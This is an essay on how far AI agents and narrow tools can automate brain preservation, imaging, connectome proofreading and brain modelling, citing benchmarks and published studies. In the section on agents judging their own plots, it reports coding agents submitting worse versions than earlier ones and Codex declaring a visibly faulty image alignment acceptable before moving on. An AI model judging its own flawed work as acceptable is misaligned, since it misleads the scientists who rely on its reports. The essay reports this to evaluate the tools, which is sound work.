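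Zhong and colleagues tested the stages separately. The best language models interpreted all 18 test requests correctly. In 33 preparation cases, the strongest model's code passed every check 84.8% of the time, although the paper's conclusion gives 72.7%, the rate of three weaker models. Joining each person's scans into one dataset was hardest, and the more capable models got only three or four of eight cases entirely right. The built-in check doesn't make up for these failures because it covers things like file names and headers, so a correctly named file could still contain a brain with a piece of cortex missing.

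The system's main result is a score of 0.95 for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, which means it has a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. The developers used cross-validation, in which a model trains on some subjects, predicts the rest, and repeats this until it has made a prediction for every subject.

The score is an indirect measure of the agent's work, since Zhong and colleagues did not compare it with the score of a pipeline written by a specialist. Missing scans may also have raised the score. Among people who had one type of PET scan, 13% had Alzheimer's, compared with 41% of those who lacked that scan. The system substituted a neutral value for each missing scan, but the model that combined the scans could still have learned to associate a missing scan with Alzheimer's.

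NEXUS has more demanding quality control. One agent calculates quality measures for all the scans and picks out the unusual ones. A model that can interpret images then examines these, zooming in where necessary, and passes or fails each one. The supervisor can then exclude a scan, change a setting or switch to different software.

Han and colleagues evaluated the finished workflow on people whose scans the agents had not seen, a stronger test than NeuroAgent's. They used one dataset on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and one on Alzheimer's, with 200 people in each. They report that the workflow made better predictions than standard fixed workflows, and that agreement between the quality-control agent and human raters was moderate.

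Moderate agreement matters because the agent's verdict can decide which brains stay in the dataset. But human analysts do not provide a fixed standard either. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 70 teams analysed the same functional MRI data. No two teams chose the same workflow, and their conclusions differed.

NEXUS adapts its workflow to predict a diagnosis, and the processing that predicts a diagnosis best may not preserve the most accurate picture of the brain. A laboratory that wanted measurements for an emulation would have to give the agent a different measure of success.

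NS-Copilot handles the data closest to what an emulation needs, since one of its three tests uses the firings of individual neurons. The system can use nine specialised models, each pretrained on large collections of neural recordings. Its planner ranks the suitable models, and its coder writes a program to run the first. If the result beats a target score, which by default is the score a separate coding agent achieved on the same task, the system stops. Otherwise it tries the next model. If none of the ranked models beats the target, the controller looks for the cause of the weak results and orders either a small repair or a new plan.

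In eight trials on each dataset, NS-Copilot scored higher than every other system tested on the main measure. It scored 57.2 out of 100 on an Alzheimer's task, against 51.0 for the next best system, and 71.3 against 65.5 on a Parkinson's task. On the third task, predicting from the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain whether the animal would lick to the left or the right, it led by only 74.4 to 74.0, a gap much smaller than the variation between trials.

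These scores probably overstate the system's performance, because the system also used them to decide which model to keep and when to stop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ran a second test without the search. They fixed one specialised model in advance for each task and used the held-out data only once, at the end. Scores were higher than those of the same pipeline without a specialised model by 13.3 points on the Alzheimer's task, 6.8 on the mouse task and 0.7 on the Parkinson's task. The specialised models therefore seem to help on two of the three tasks. This test did not compare NS-Copilot with rival agents, so the claim that it beats them still depends on the earlier scores.

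The agents added little by themselves. Without the specialised models, NS-Copilot's first attempts scored slightly below a coding agent that wrote its own analysis. The controller's revisions were no better than chance. In 48 runs on the Alzheimer's data, two rounds of revision improved 20 results and worsened 20. Keeping the best of the three attempts raised the average score by 3.8 points, but this selection could not have lowered the average, because the first attempt was one of the three. Most of NS-Copilot's measurable benefit therefore came from the narrow models its agents connected, which other researchers had trained on neural data.

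The held-out test also suggests that results from only a few runs can be unreliable. On the Parkinson's task, the specialised model led by 5.1 points after three runs, but by 0.7 after eight.

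## How much of the mapping of a brain can be left to AI?

The neuroscience agents described so far start from data that other people have collected, whereas mapping starts from a brain. Its first two stages, preservation and imaging, are mostly physical work. AI has changed them much less than segmentation and proofreading, which take place on computers.

### Preserving the tissue

Laboratory staff preserve a brain with chemicals and stain it so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. They have to choose the chemicals, their strength and how long the tissue spends in them. They may not discover a bad choice until a microscope has scanned the block, because the stain can miss a region deep inside tissue that looks sound from the outside. Larger brains make this harder. *The mind of a mouse*, which makes the case for a mouse connectome, lists hurdles that include staining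 nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and cutting it into sections without losing any.

A spoiled block is the greatest loss when researchers have already recorded the animal's brain activity. Schons describes a project in which researchers from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then scanned the same animal's brain. They succeeded after hundreds of attempts, and the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. If the fixation had failed, the recording would have lost its value too, because another fish would have had different wiring.

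Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the pipeline enormously, but doubts it will do the same for work whose pace depends on chemistry and on manual skills that take years to learn. A narrow tool could still help improve the recipe. Like the robot scientist Adam, it could vary chemical concentrations and soaking times within limits people set, test them on spare tissue and score the resulting images. A general-purpose agent would have to wait for the same reactions.

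### Running the microscopes

Before imaging starts, staff choose a type of microscope and a resolution. During the run, a person or software has to keep the instrument aligned and in focus, and decide whether to rescan a section. A run can last years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the volume of a fruit fly's brain as 0.0175 cubic millimetres, a mouse's as about 500 and a human's as about 1.2 million.

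The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain with one kind of light microscope would take roughly 900,000 years of machine time, even with tissue swollen in a gel. Faster optics could reduce this to about 16,000 machine-years at a cost of perhaps $4 billion, but the systems that are already fast enough do not yet have the necessary resolution.

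Many imaging faults become apparent only during segmentation. Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025), in *ConnectomeBench*, explain that missing, damaged or unevenly stained sections make software lose track of a neuron. To allow for such gaps, they had to search up to 880 nanometres away for the rest of a neuron, or 22 sections at a typical thickness of 40 nanometres. Staff can rescan a damaged section if it still exists. But some microscopes remove each layer of tissue after scanning it, so a fault that nobody notices at the time is permanent.

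Evidence on whether an agent could run such an instrument comes from X-ray physics. In 2026, researchers tested an "AI X-ray scientist", built on an off-the-shelf language model, at SLAC, a US national laboratory. Scientists there study crystals by scattering X-rays off them, but they first have to determine which way the crystal is facing, which uses up expensive machine time. According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment*, the agent found the crystal's orientation by sending commands to the instrument, reading the scattering pattern and making adjustments. When a motor that positions the sample malfunctioned, the agent noticed, changed its approach and used what it had learned in later steps.

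This is the university's own account of work by its staff, and it describes the test as the steps of a simulated experiment at a real facility. Texas Materials Institute's *Zhantao Chen publishes new article on AI assisted tool* adds that the study tested sample alignment. Microscopes need aligning too, and their motors fail, so this part of the result should transfer to brain imaging. But the agent could see from the next scattering pattern whether an adjustment had worked, and a poor adjustment mainly wasted time. A mistake with a brain section can destroy tissue or stay hidden for months. The test also provides little evidence about whether an agent could perform reliably for five years.

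Other work on large instruments supports this caution. *EAA* (2026) presents agents for routine jobs at X-ray facilities, such as tuning optics, and acknowledges a gap between current systems and the complexity of real experiments. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) notes that most demonstrations of scientific agents have been in simulations or where little was at stake. Berkeley Lab's assistant for its particle accelerator writes a plan that staff can review before the assistant operates any hardware. The software also restricts which machine settings the assistant may change.

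Narrow tools are probably enough for the imaging. A fixed program can measure sharpness, compare each section with its neighbours and stop the microscope when something looks wrong. An agent might save time by fixing a fault at night that would otherwise leave the microscope idle until morning, but the laboratory could complete the map without one.

### How segmentation goes wrong

Segmentation software can make two kinds of mistake. In a false split, it divides one neuron into separate pieces, so the neuron loses every synapse on the pieces that were cut off. In a false merge, it joins pieces of different neurons, so one cell appears to have another's connections. An emulation built on a map with false merges would send signals along routes that do not exist in the brain.

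*An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* handled this trade-off in two stages. The team first used a flood-filling network, which starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. They deliberately let it produce too many pieces so that almost none would contain parts of two cells. Software then joined the pieces that seemed to belong together. Too many pieces are preferable because false merges generally take people longer to correct than false splits, as Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autoproof*.

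Segmentation already depends on narrow AI, and the best tools take the shape of whole neurons into account. Google's PATHFINDER proposes ways to join fragments, then scores how much the result looks like a real neuron. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes how Google researchers trained a second model on 1,795 mouse axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, and used it to generate millions of artificial ones. Adding these to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors on held-out axons by 4.4%.

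### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023, Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it would cost $7–21 billion, which is more than 95% of the combined cost. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* puts the proofreading labour at about 100,000 person-years. Later figures give very different totals, as the table shows. The calculations assume 70 million neurons, 500 cubic millimetres of tissue and 2,000 working hours a year.

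| Basis | Person-years of proofreading |
|---|---|
| 40 hours for each mouse neuron, a figure from Schons | 1.4 million |
| Wellcome's estimate | 100,000 |
| 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour with PATHFINDER, also from Schons | 3,700 |
| A 4.4% saving worth 157 person-years, from Januszewski and Rieger | 3,600 |

Wellcome's estimate works out at about three hours per neuron, so it already assumed proofreading would be much faster than the 40 hours or more that Schons says a mouse neuron can take. The two lowest figures agree closely, but both concern PATHFINDER, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. Both also extrapolate from small samples of mouse tissue to a whole brain, and other regions may cause different errors.

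Wellcome's figures imply a cost of $70,000–210,000 per person-year, so 3,600 person-years would cost roughly $250–760 million. That is a huge reduction, but still more than the $100 million for which Schons thinks a full mouse connectome may now be possible. His figure also relies on cheaper imaging in swollen tissue and on protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. Elsewhere in the same essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit that develops the barcodes, projects that its method will cut the total cost at least a hundredfold, which would bring Wellcome's estimate down to about $70–210 million.

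Mapping even a small brain still takes a lot of human work. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts spent three years proofreading the map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, an estimated 44 person-years of work. The map contains 166,000 neurons. A mouse has more than 400 times as many, and each is larger and more intricate.

### Autoproof: learning from human corrections

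Huang and colleagues, who work at Janelia, built Autoproof for the same male fly. Its segmentation contained about 90 million pieces, far too many to check one by one, so the proofreaders divided the work into three tasks:

- cleaving: cut apart false merges;
- focused proofreading: decide whether to join two particular pieces at a place the software has marked;
- orphan linking: take a loose fragment and find the neuron it belongs to.

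Every human decision in focused proofreading is also a labelled training example. Autoproof's main network learned from 40,000 of them. For each proposed join, it receives a cube of the microscope image about one micrometre wide, with the two pieces marked, and returns a score for "merge" or "don't merge". A second network assesses the shape of the joined pieces across almost ten micrometres. A third component checks whether the pieces share the same synaptic partners, as parts of one neuron often do. A final classifier combines the three scores.

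Huang and colleagues tested Autoproof on 20,000 further decisions, in which people had accepted about 20% of the proposed joins. It achieved 90% precision (nine in ten of the joins it recommended were right) and 90% recall (it found nine in ten of the joins that people had accepted). Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 proposals, of which 2,000 are correct. Autoproof would recommend 2,000, including 1,800 of the correct ones. Proofreaders could check only those 2,000, reject the 200 mistakes, and obtain 90% of the useful joins for 20% of the work. Nobody would examine the other 200 correct joins. The paper's conclusion gives the reduction in time as 20%, but the correct figure by this calculation is 80%, which matches the abstract.

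In a second application, the software made corrections without human approval. The team took about a million unexamined fragments, each with 10 to 100 synapses. A fixed program listed the proofread neurons that touched each fragment, and the main network scored every possible join. Two proofreaders reviewed a random sample of 2,000 proposed joins. They sometimes disagreed, so the team set a strict threshold at which one proofreader's judgements implied an error rate below 3%.

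Autoproof joined 200,000 fragments automatically, which would have taken a person about four years. As a result, the proportion of synapses with both partners identified rose by 1.3 percentage points. An error rate just under 3% would mean up to 6,000 wrong joins. That may be acceptable, since these fragments would otherwise have remained unattached, but people who build an emulation from the map need to know which joins nobody has checked. Although Autoproof acts on its own scores here, it is still a narrow tool, because people set the threshold and a fixed program determines the next step.

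### ConnectomeBench: asking general language models

Brown and colleagues at MIT took almost the opposite approach, asking general language models with no training for the task to make proofreading decisions. They gave the models top, side and front views of each reconstructed piece, but not the microscope images, and asked questions about the piece.

One task was to identify a piece as, for example, a single neuron, several merged neurons or a nucleus. The best models scored 53% on fly data and 82% on mouse data, compared with 20–25% for guessing. The other tasks concerned splits and merges. The table compares the best language model with ResNet-50, a small image network that the team trained for each task, and with trained students who judged about 50 examples of each kind.

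| Question | Best language model (fly / mouse) | ResNet-50 (fly / mouse) | People (fly / mouse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should these two pieces be joined? | 75% / 79% | 72% / 67% | 84% / 90% |
| Which of two candidates should be joined to this piece, if either? | 83% / 85% | 72% / 69% | 90% / 92% |
| Does this piece contain a false merge? | 63% / 62% | 77% / 80% | 74% / 80% |
| Which of two pieces contains a false merge, if either? | 74% / 70% | 57% / 54% | 84% / 80% |

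The language models did fairly well on splits and badly at spotting a merge in a single piece. Brown and colleagues read the explanations OpenAI's o4-mini gave and found false assumptions, for example that a large gap between two pieces meant they could not belong together. The team then added seven rules of thumb to the prompt, and without retraining, o4-mini's score on the first question rose from 63% to 75% for the fly and from 68% to 79% for the mouse. The team had written the rules after studying errors in the mouse data, so the gain on fly data is better evidence that the rules work in general.

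These models were from 2025. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and this time used the microscope images. The data came from a much larger successor to ConnectomeBench. They gave the two commercial models either no examples or four examples, and compared them with specialist image networks and with smaller open models that they fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled cases. The scores in the table average the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so guessing gives 50%.

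| Decision | Best commercial model | Best fine-tuned open model | Best specialist network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, mouse | 76.4 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Merge, mouse | 68.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Split, fly | 74.4 | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| Merge, fly | 67.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| Split, human | not tested | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| Merge, human | not tested | 77.3 | 66.9 |
| Split, zebrafish | not tested | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| Merge, zebrafish | not tested | 82.7 | 74.7 |

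A newer general-purpose model therefore still needed training on this kind of image. On the mouse and fly data, small specialist networks were about as accurate as the fine-tuned models and took less computing power to run.

The human and zebrafish results are more favourable to general-purpose models. Neither the fine-tuned models nor the specialist networks had trained on those species, yet the fine-tuned models were clearly better at finding merges. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that broad earlier training gives the fine-tuned models context that the small specialist networks lack. The dataset's standard test set contains only 60 merge decisions for human tissue and 54 for zebrafish, so the size of the advantage may be uncertain. If the advantage holds up, a laboratory starting on a new species could benefit from a general-purpose model, though only for answering yes-or-no questions.

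More labelled data may achieve the same end. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions from four species for *ConnectomeBench2*, which supplied the data for the second test. They report that a single vision network trained on these decisions matches human accuracy in correcting splits and identifying merges. The network can be less accurate on unfamiliar tissue, but they found that they could predict where by measuring how far new data differ from the training data. A laboratory could use such a measure to decide which cases to send to people. *Probe-EM* (2026) offers another way to reduce labelling, using software that checks suspected splits without training on the new dataset and leaves a person in charge.

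### When the local image is not enough

Proofreaders can resolve many errors by looking at one spot to see whether a membrane separates two pieces. Other errors require a wider view. If a neuron breaks off at a missing section, the proofreader has to compare the direction and thickness of the fibres on both sides of the gap. A false merge may look smooth at the point of contact but produce a cell with two cell bodies or an axon that doubles back.

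A classifier can use more than the local image, so a wider view does not necessarily require an agent. PATHFINDER evaluates the shape that a join would produce, and Autoproof compares synaptic partners. In Autoproof's test, information about shape and partners improved only slightly on the one-micrometre image. But that test probably understates the value of context, because the segmentation software had already found the likely joins.

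Repairing a false merge is harder than noticing it. *ContactCut* (2026) points out that reports of human-level performance cover identifying merges, but not correcting them. A correction also requires deciding where to cut, and a bad cut can separate a branch from the neuron it belongs to. *ContactCut* treats this as a choice among the points of contact inside the merged object, based on how a cut at each would divide it. An earlier system, RLCorrector, which Brown and colleagues describe, used agents trained by trial and error to find, classify and correct both false merges and false splits. Such agents choose their next step, but only for proofreading, so they don't need a general-purpose model either.

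In both language-model tests, the models answered questions about a fixed set of pictures and did not control proofreading software. An agent that could rotate the neuron, follow it for a distance and return to the doubtful spot might do much better than these scores suggest. But it would have to outperform networks that already approach human accuracy, and at a low cost per edit, since the first complete fly connectome took about three million edits.

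General judgement is more clearly useful for working out why the software fails. Researchers did this when they read o4-mini's explanations and found its mistaken assumption about gaps. A coding agent might be able to take over this work, although these studies did not test that. A small human team could also keep up with it, since one diagnosis can improve thousands of decisions.

People also decide which neurons to work on first. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports more than a million edits to the reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain by September 2024. Some cells were much more complete than others because scientists had corrected the ones they needed for their own studies. An emulation needs more even coverage, which a simple rule can help provide. At Janelia, for example, orphan linking starts with the fragments that have the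 most synapses.

Neither agents nor classifiers can resolve some errors, because the images don't contain enough information. The Janelia proofreaders who reviewed Autoproof's joins could mark such cases "indeterminate". By that stage, it is usually too late to collect more information. Barcodes could supply some of what is missing, but only if the laboratory decides to use them before it images the brain.

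## How much of the modelling of a brain can be left to AI?

A finished connectome doesn't provide most of the numbers a working model needs, so researchers also have to analyse recordings from a living brain and fit the model to them. AI systems do much of this work well when people give them a precise specification or a score to improve, but they do much worse when they have to judge their own results.

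### What a connectome leaves open

Many models describe a neuron's activity with an equation like this one:

r = σ(g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … − b))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activities of the neurons that send it signals, and each w is the strength of a synapse. The threshold b sets how much input the neuron needs, and the gain g sets how sharply it responds. The function σ keeps the result between zero and one.

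The connectome shows which neurons provide input, and therefore which values of w are zero, but not how large the others are. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, electron microscopes reveal very little about the molecules at a synapse or in a cell's membrane. Those molecules largely determine w, b and g. It can even be uncertain whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target.

Recordings of activity narrow the range of possible parameter values, but often not to a single set. If a modeller halves every w and b in the equation and doubles g, the predicted activity stays the same. Recordings therefore can't show whether a neuron has strong synapses and a low gain or weak synapses and a high gain. A researcher can tell the two apart only by intervening, for example by injecting a small current, which has twice the effect in the high-gain version.

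Chemicals such as dopamine also change how neurons respond, so the same wiring may need different values of w, b and g when the animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can track these chemicals in only a few places at once and that most models leave them out.

Somebody therefore has to choose what to measure and what to assume. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes measuring as much as possible, starting with the worm. Researchers would use light to activate one neuron at a time, record how all the others respond, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animals. Existing data on the worm's genes, wiring and activity are hard to combine because they come from different individuals. Modellers would still have to choose between building each neuron up from its molecules and treating it as a unit with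 a measured response.

### Recording activity

No method yet records more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every firing. Laboratories have to trade coverage against speed, duration and tissue damage, and the light used to image neurons can harm them. Recording time is therefore scarce, and an AI agent could help decide how to use it.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, suggests giving an AI agent a model that predicts how neurons will respond to a given image. The agent can then test images on the model with almost no effort before anyone shows one to an animal. But the model has learned only from earlier recordings, so its predictions may be poor for unfamiliar kinds of image. According to the study, researchers will probably keep deciding what counts as a discovery, at least in the near term.

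Raw recordings are films or voltage traces, and software has to find the cells in them and correct for movement. Narrow programs already do this for zebrafish. General agents are not ready to replace them, since BrainPilot and its rivals scored at most 0.18 out of 1 at tracking the neurons of a moving worm.

### Analysing an experiment

The best evidence on data analysis comes from *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on an optogenetics study of fruit flies. In such a study, researchers switch chosen neurons on or off with light and infer what those neurons do from the flies' behaviour. Emulation needs causal evidence of this kind.

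The team divided the analysis into seven stages, each of which would take a scientist between a few hours and several months to program. They tested two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model ran in its developer's own harness and in a third harness, Terminus-2, and each of the four combinations attempted every stage three times. For most stages, an agent developed its program on a small sample of the data and passed if the program met the required standard on at least 95% of the full set.

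| Stage | What the agent received | Passes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Track several flies in a video | Raw video | 0 |
| Convert positions to common coordinates | Tracks and the size of the arena | 8 |
| Locate 21 points on each fly's body | Labelled images and a target accuracy | 9 |
| Calculate features of movement | Equations | 10 |
| Detect walking | Labelled examples | 11 |
| Separate the swing and stance of each leg | A few labelled examples | 2 |
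| Test whether the light changed the flies' steps | The statistical test and its thresholds | 8 |

These results are useful because a laboratory could save weeks on some stages. But none of the agents could carry out the whole analysis. Claude Code and Codex each made six attempts, three with instructions for every stage and three with only the raw data and the scientific goal. All 12 attempts failed at the final statistical comparison.

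Poor tracking of the flies was only one of the causes. When Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' tracks with correct ones, the final stage still failed every time. When they supplied correct results for all the earlier stages, it succeeded in three of six runs. The agents also did worse at training models within the long task than when given that task separately, even though these models did not depend on the earlier stages. Nearly half of the model files broke the required format, and the agents tended to use simpler methods.

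The errors in the full analysis would be easy to miss. Across the 12 attempts, the agents found a significant effect on behaviour in only one of 48 cases. A laboratory that trusted the output would have concluded that the neurons hardly affected behaviour.

### When agents judge their own plots

Horstmann and colleagues found that the agents struggled most when they were not told how to measure success. In body tracking, they had no correct answers to compare with and had to judge their own results. They produced more than one version of the tracking program in eight runs. In six of those, they submitted a version that was worse than an earlier one, and in four of those six it was worse than the first. When locating body points, they produced more than one version in 11 runs. They improved on their first version in all 11 and submitted their best in nine.

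Scientists usually check tracking by drawing the computed positions on top of the video. The agents tried this too, but often misread the images. In one run, Codex was rotating images of flies so that they all pointed the same way, and a bug left them visibly crooked. It looked at an image, attributed the problem to the wings and tried a different fix, which changed nothing. It then judged the alignment acceptable and began training a model on the images. In every task where agents looked at images, they misused or misread them more often than they used them to make an improvement.

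The missing criterion is probably only part of the explanation. Body tracking is hard in itself, because flies touch and hide one another. The agents also usually succeeded at calculating features of movement without a score to guide them, since the equations specified exactly what to produce. The failures on leg movements were also much closer to a pass than those on body tracking. Doubling the permitted error for leg movements would have raised the number of passes from two to eight, but a looser standard for body tracking would still have produced none.

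A change to one task provides more direct evidence. At first, the instructions for locating body points included no measure of success, and the results were too inaccurate to use in later stages. Once the researchers added a measure and a target, the agents began to check their work against them.

People had to write these criteria, and their own standard was imperfect. While preparing the tests, Horstmann and colleagues found a bug in the scientists' reference code and errors in feature definitions that several rounds of peer review had missed. The results also come from only one pipeline, and developers have since replaced the models tested, so current agents may do better.

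### Searching for a program that predicts activity

Prediction of brain activity has a much clearer score. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that uses such scores to search through possible programs.

1. People provide a description of the problem, the data and code that scores any solution.
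2. A language model writes a program, which the system runs and scores.
3. A fixed rule selects one of the programs written so far.
4. The language model rewrites that program, and the system scores the new version and adds it to the collection. The process then returns to step 3.

At step 3, the rule picks the program u with the highest value of

R(u) + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + V(u)).

R(u) is high if the program scored well compared with the others. Here n is the number of programs so far, V(u) is the number of times the search has visited u or its descendants, and N is the total of these visits. The second term therefore favours programs that the search has visited less often, and the constant c sets how strongly. If one approach stops improving, the system can go back to any earlier program and try a different approach. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

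ERA is less autonomous than a coding agent because a fixed program controls the order of the steps. It still relies on a general-purpose model to write the code.

Aygün and colleagues applied it to ZAPBench, a public benchmark introduced in *ZAPBench* (2025). The data come from a single zebrafish larva that watched visual patterns for two hours while a microscope recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons at 7,879 time points, slightly under a second apart. A program receives four time steps of activity and must predict up to 32 more, or about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity. The search used one part of the recording to train each program and another to score it, and Aygün and colleagues kept a third part for the final test.

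The best program beat every existing method except at predicting a single step ahead, where a model that processes the raw video did better. A separate search then produced a program that did best at that task. Both programs took less than two hours to train on one modest graphics processor, while the video model took 36 hours on 16 much more powerful ones.

The score made this possible because it didn't depend on human opinion, so the system could test hundreds of programs without anyone reading them. A bad idea used up only some computing time. The held-out part of the recording provided an independent check on the program that scored best.

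The winning programs predict activity without representing any synapses, so they are not emulations. As a first step towards biological detail, the researchers also asked ERA to use Jaxley, a simulator of realistic neurons. The model calculated each neuron's electrical activity separately, then applied a learned correction in place of the connections between them. It matched some of the simpler forecasting methods but not the video model. The team did not yet have this fish's wiring, which other researchers are reconstructing.

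### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Nobody knows the correct model of a real fish's brain, so a program's model can't be checked against it. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, avoided this problem by applying the same search to a simulated zebrafish. They knew every connection among its 36 neural units, which control how the fish responds to moving patterns. The search used three kinds of visual motion, and they held back a fourth to test whether the resulting models generalised.

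When the search was free to find any program with a low error, its best models predicted the familiar patterns very well but the new one badly. They relied on statistical shortcuts, and their internal connections did not match those of the simulated fish. When Lueckmann and colleagues also gave the search information about which units were connected, it recovered approximately the right connection strengths and correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit. The resulting models also predicted the new pattern well.

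This is encouraging for emulation because connectomes provide that kind of information. A wiring diagram, a record of what the animal saw and a recording of its activity may together determine much that none of them does alone. But the test was far easier than modelling a real brain. The simulation had 36 units instead of tens of thousands, and the researchers could observe all of them without the usual measurement problems.

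The study also shows how a badly chosen score can make a search reject the right answer. Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true model of the circuit only the past activity, not what the fish was seeing. The circuit falls quiet without visual input, so the model predicted silence while the fish was still watching the pattern. Its predictions were worse than a crude guess that activity would stay at its recent average, so an automated search would have discarded it.

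Newer agents seem to have a similar weakness. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 26 research problems, ten from neuroscience, including some based on a simulation of the worm's nervous system. The agents could run up to 1,000 experiments in four hours, and had to submit a working model and an explanation of the mechanism. Across all fields, GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% for predictive accuracy, close to the 48.8% for models developed by human scientists. But its explanations supported only 29.4% of the scientific insights on the researchers' list, while the human scientists' explanations supported 69.7%. The best agent on this measure, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 42.4%. Each agent also violated basic scientific assumptions on at least ten of the 26 problems.

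The comparison somewhat favours the human scientists, because some of the insights on the list came from their published work and they had no four-hour limit. Another limitation is that two language models did the marking. Even so, the agents came much closer to the human standard on prediction than on insight, although they knew that insight would count.

### A new formula for tuning curves

A search can lead to understanding if people design it well, as one laboratory found when studying the mouse visual cortex. Many neurons there respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and a tuning curve shows how the response falls off as the angle changes. According to The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, written by members of the laboratory, the standard formula for this curve fitted single neurons fairly well, but the neurons' combined activity varied in many more independent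 ways than the formula predicted.

The laboratory wrote a program that scored how well any proposed formula fitted the recordings. A language model then suggested formulas, looked at plots of where earlier attempts had gone wrong and suggested more. It tested a few hundred formulas in 45 minutes for $8.25.

The main change in the winning formula was small. The standard curve is based on the bell-shaped Gaussian, which has the form

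f(d) = exp(−|d/s|^p), with p = 2,

where d is the distance from the preferred angle and s sets the width. The new formula lets p vary from neuron to neuron. When p is less than 1, the curve has a sharp point instead of a rounded top. Scientists in other fields already use this function, called a stretched exponential.

The new formula fit single neurons only modestly better, but it also matched the population's activity almost perfectly. The score had not included this property, so the search could not have adjusted the formula to fit it. That makes the result much more convincing than a better score alone. The researchers also explained mathematically why sharp peaks have this effect on the population's activity.

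According to The Transmitter, the human researchers chose the problem, data and score, and recognised why the answer mattered. They already knew that sharp peaks were necessary, but had not thought of this formula. Better formulas for neurons' responses would help emulation, but a tuning curve describes how a neuron responds, not which synapses or channels cause the response.

### Choosing the next experiment

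In all these searches, people had already collected the data or built the simulation. An agent that helps set a model's parameters may also have to decide which neurons to stimulate or silence. *Can AI Scientists Discover Neural Mechanisms?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests how well agents do this on a computer model of the whole fly brain.

The benchmark has six tasks. In each, the agent sees a summary of the model's neural activity and behaviour, proposes a hypothesis and chooses an intervention. It then updates the hypothesis and repeats until it has used up its budget of experiments. Finally, it must explain the mechanism and predict the result of an intervention it has not tried.

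The paper reports Node F1 scores for the feeding and grooming tasks. Node F1 compares the neurons in the agent's explanation with the correct ones. A score of 1 means that the agent included all the right neurons and no others.

| Approach | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 6 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that plans its experiments | 0.856 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Agent with memory only | 0.789 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
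| Agent without memory | 0.578 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A version that answered immediately, without the loop, scored 0.532 when the task left out the neurons' real names and a perfect 1.000 when it included them, presumably because it had learned about these well-studied neurons from published work. The planning agent scored 1.000 either way. The results without names are more relevant to emulation, since most neurons in a newly mapped brain will have no published work written about them.

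The paper describes the work as a pilot, not a definitive ranking. Its experiments were also much easier than real ones. A digital fly doesn't die or move out of focus, and an agent can silence any of its neurons immediately. In a living animal, light aimed at a neuron may also activate neighbouring cells, so the agent would have to consider whether the experiment had worked before updating its hypothesis.

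### Running the simulation

Once a model has its equations and parameters, most of the remaining work is computing. A single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the speed of connections between processors as the main obstacles, ahead of computing power.

Researchers can test a faster simulator by checking whether it gives the same results as a slower one they trust. The comparison may have to use short runs or average activity, because neural activity may be chaotic. Aygün and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that AI could do this kind of programming. They asked ERA to improve a standard routine for calculating integrals, using 19 examples with known answers on which the routine had failed. The new version solved 17 of 19 further examples to within 3%.

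But a simulator can accurately solve equations that misdescribe the brain. It will run just as smoothly if the modeller has left out dopamine or treated a large neuron as a single point.

### Which stages have a usable score

| Work | Usable score | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Processing recordings | Yes, if people have labelled enough examples | Whether the examples cover the difficult cases |
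| Predicting activity | Yes, the error on recordings held back from the search | Which inputs to include and which conditions to hold back |
| Setting parameters | Partly, the response to new stimuli and interventions | Which parameters the model needs and which neurons to perturb |
| Choosing experiments | Yes, if people can list the rival explanations | Whether the right explanation is on the list |
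| Speeding up a simulation | Yes, agreement with a trusted version | How much error is acceptable |
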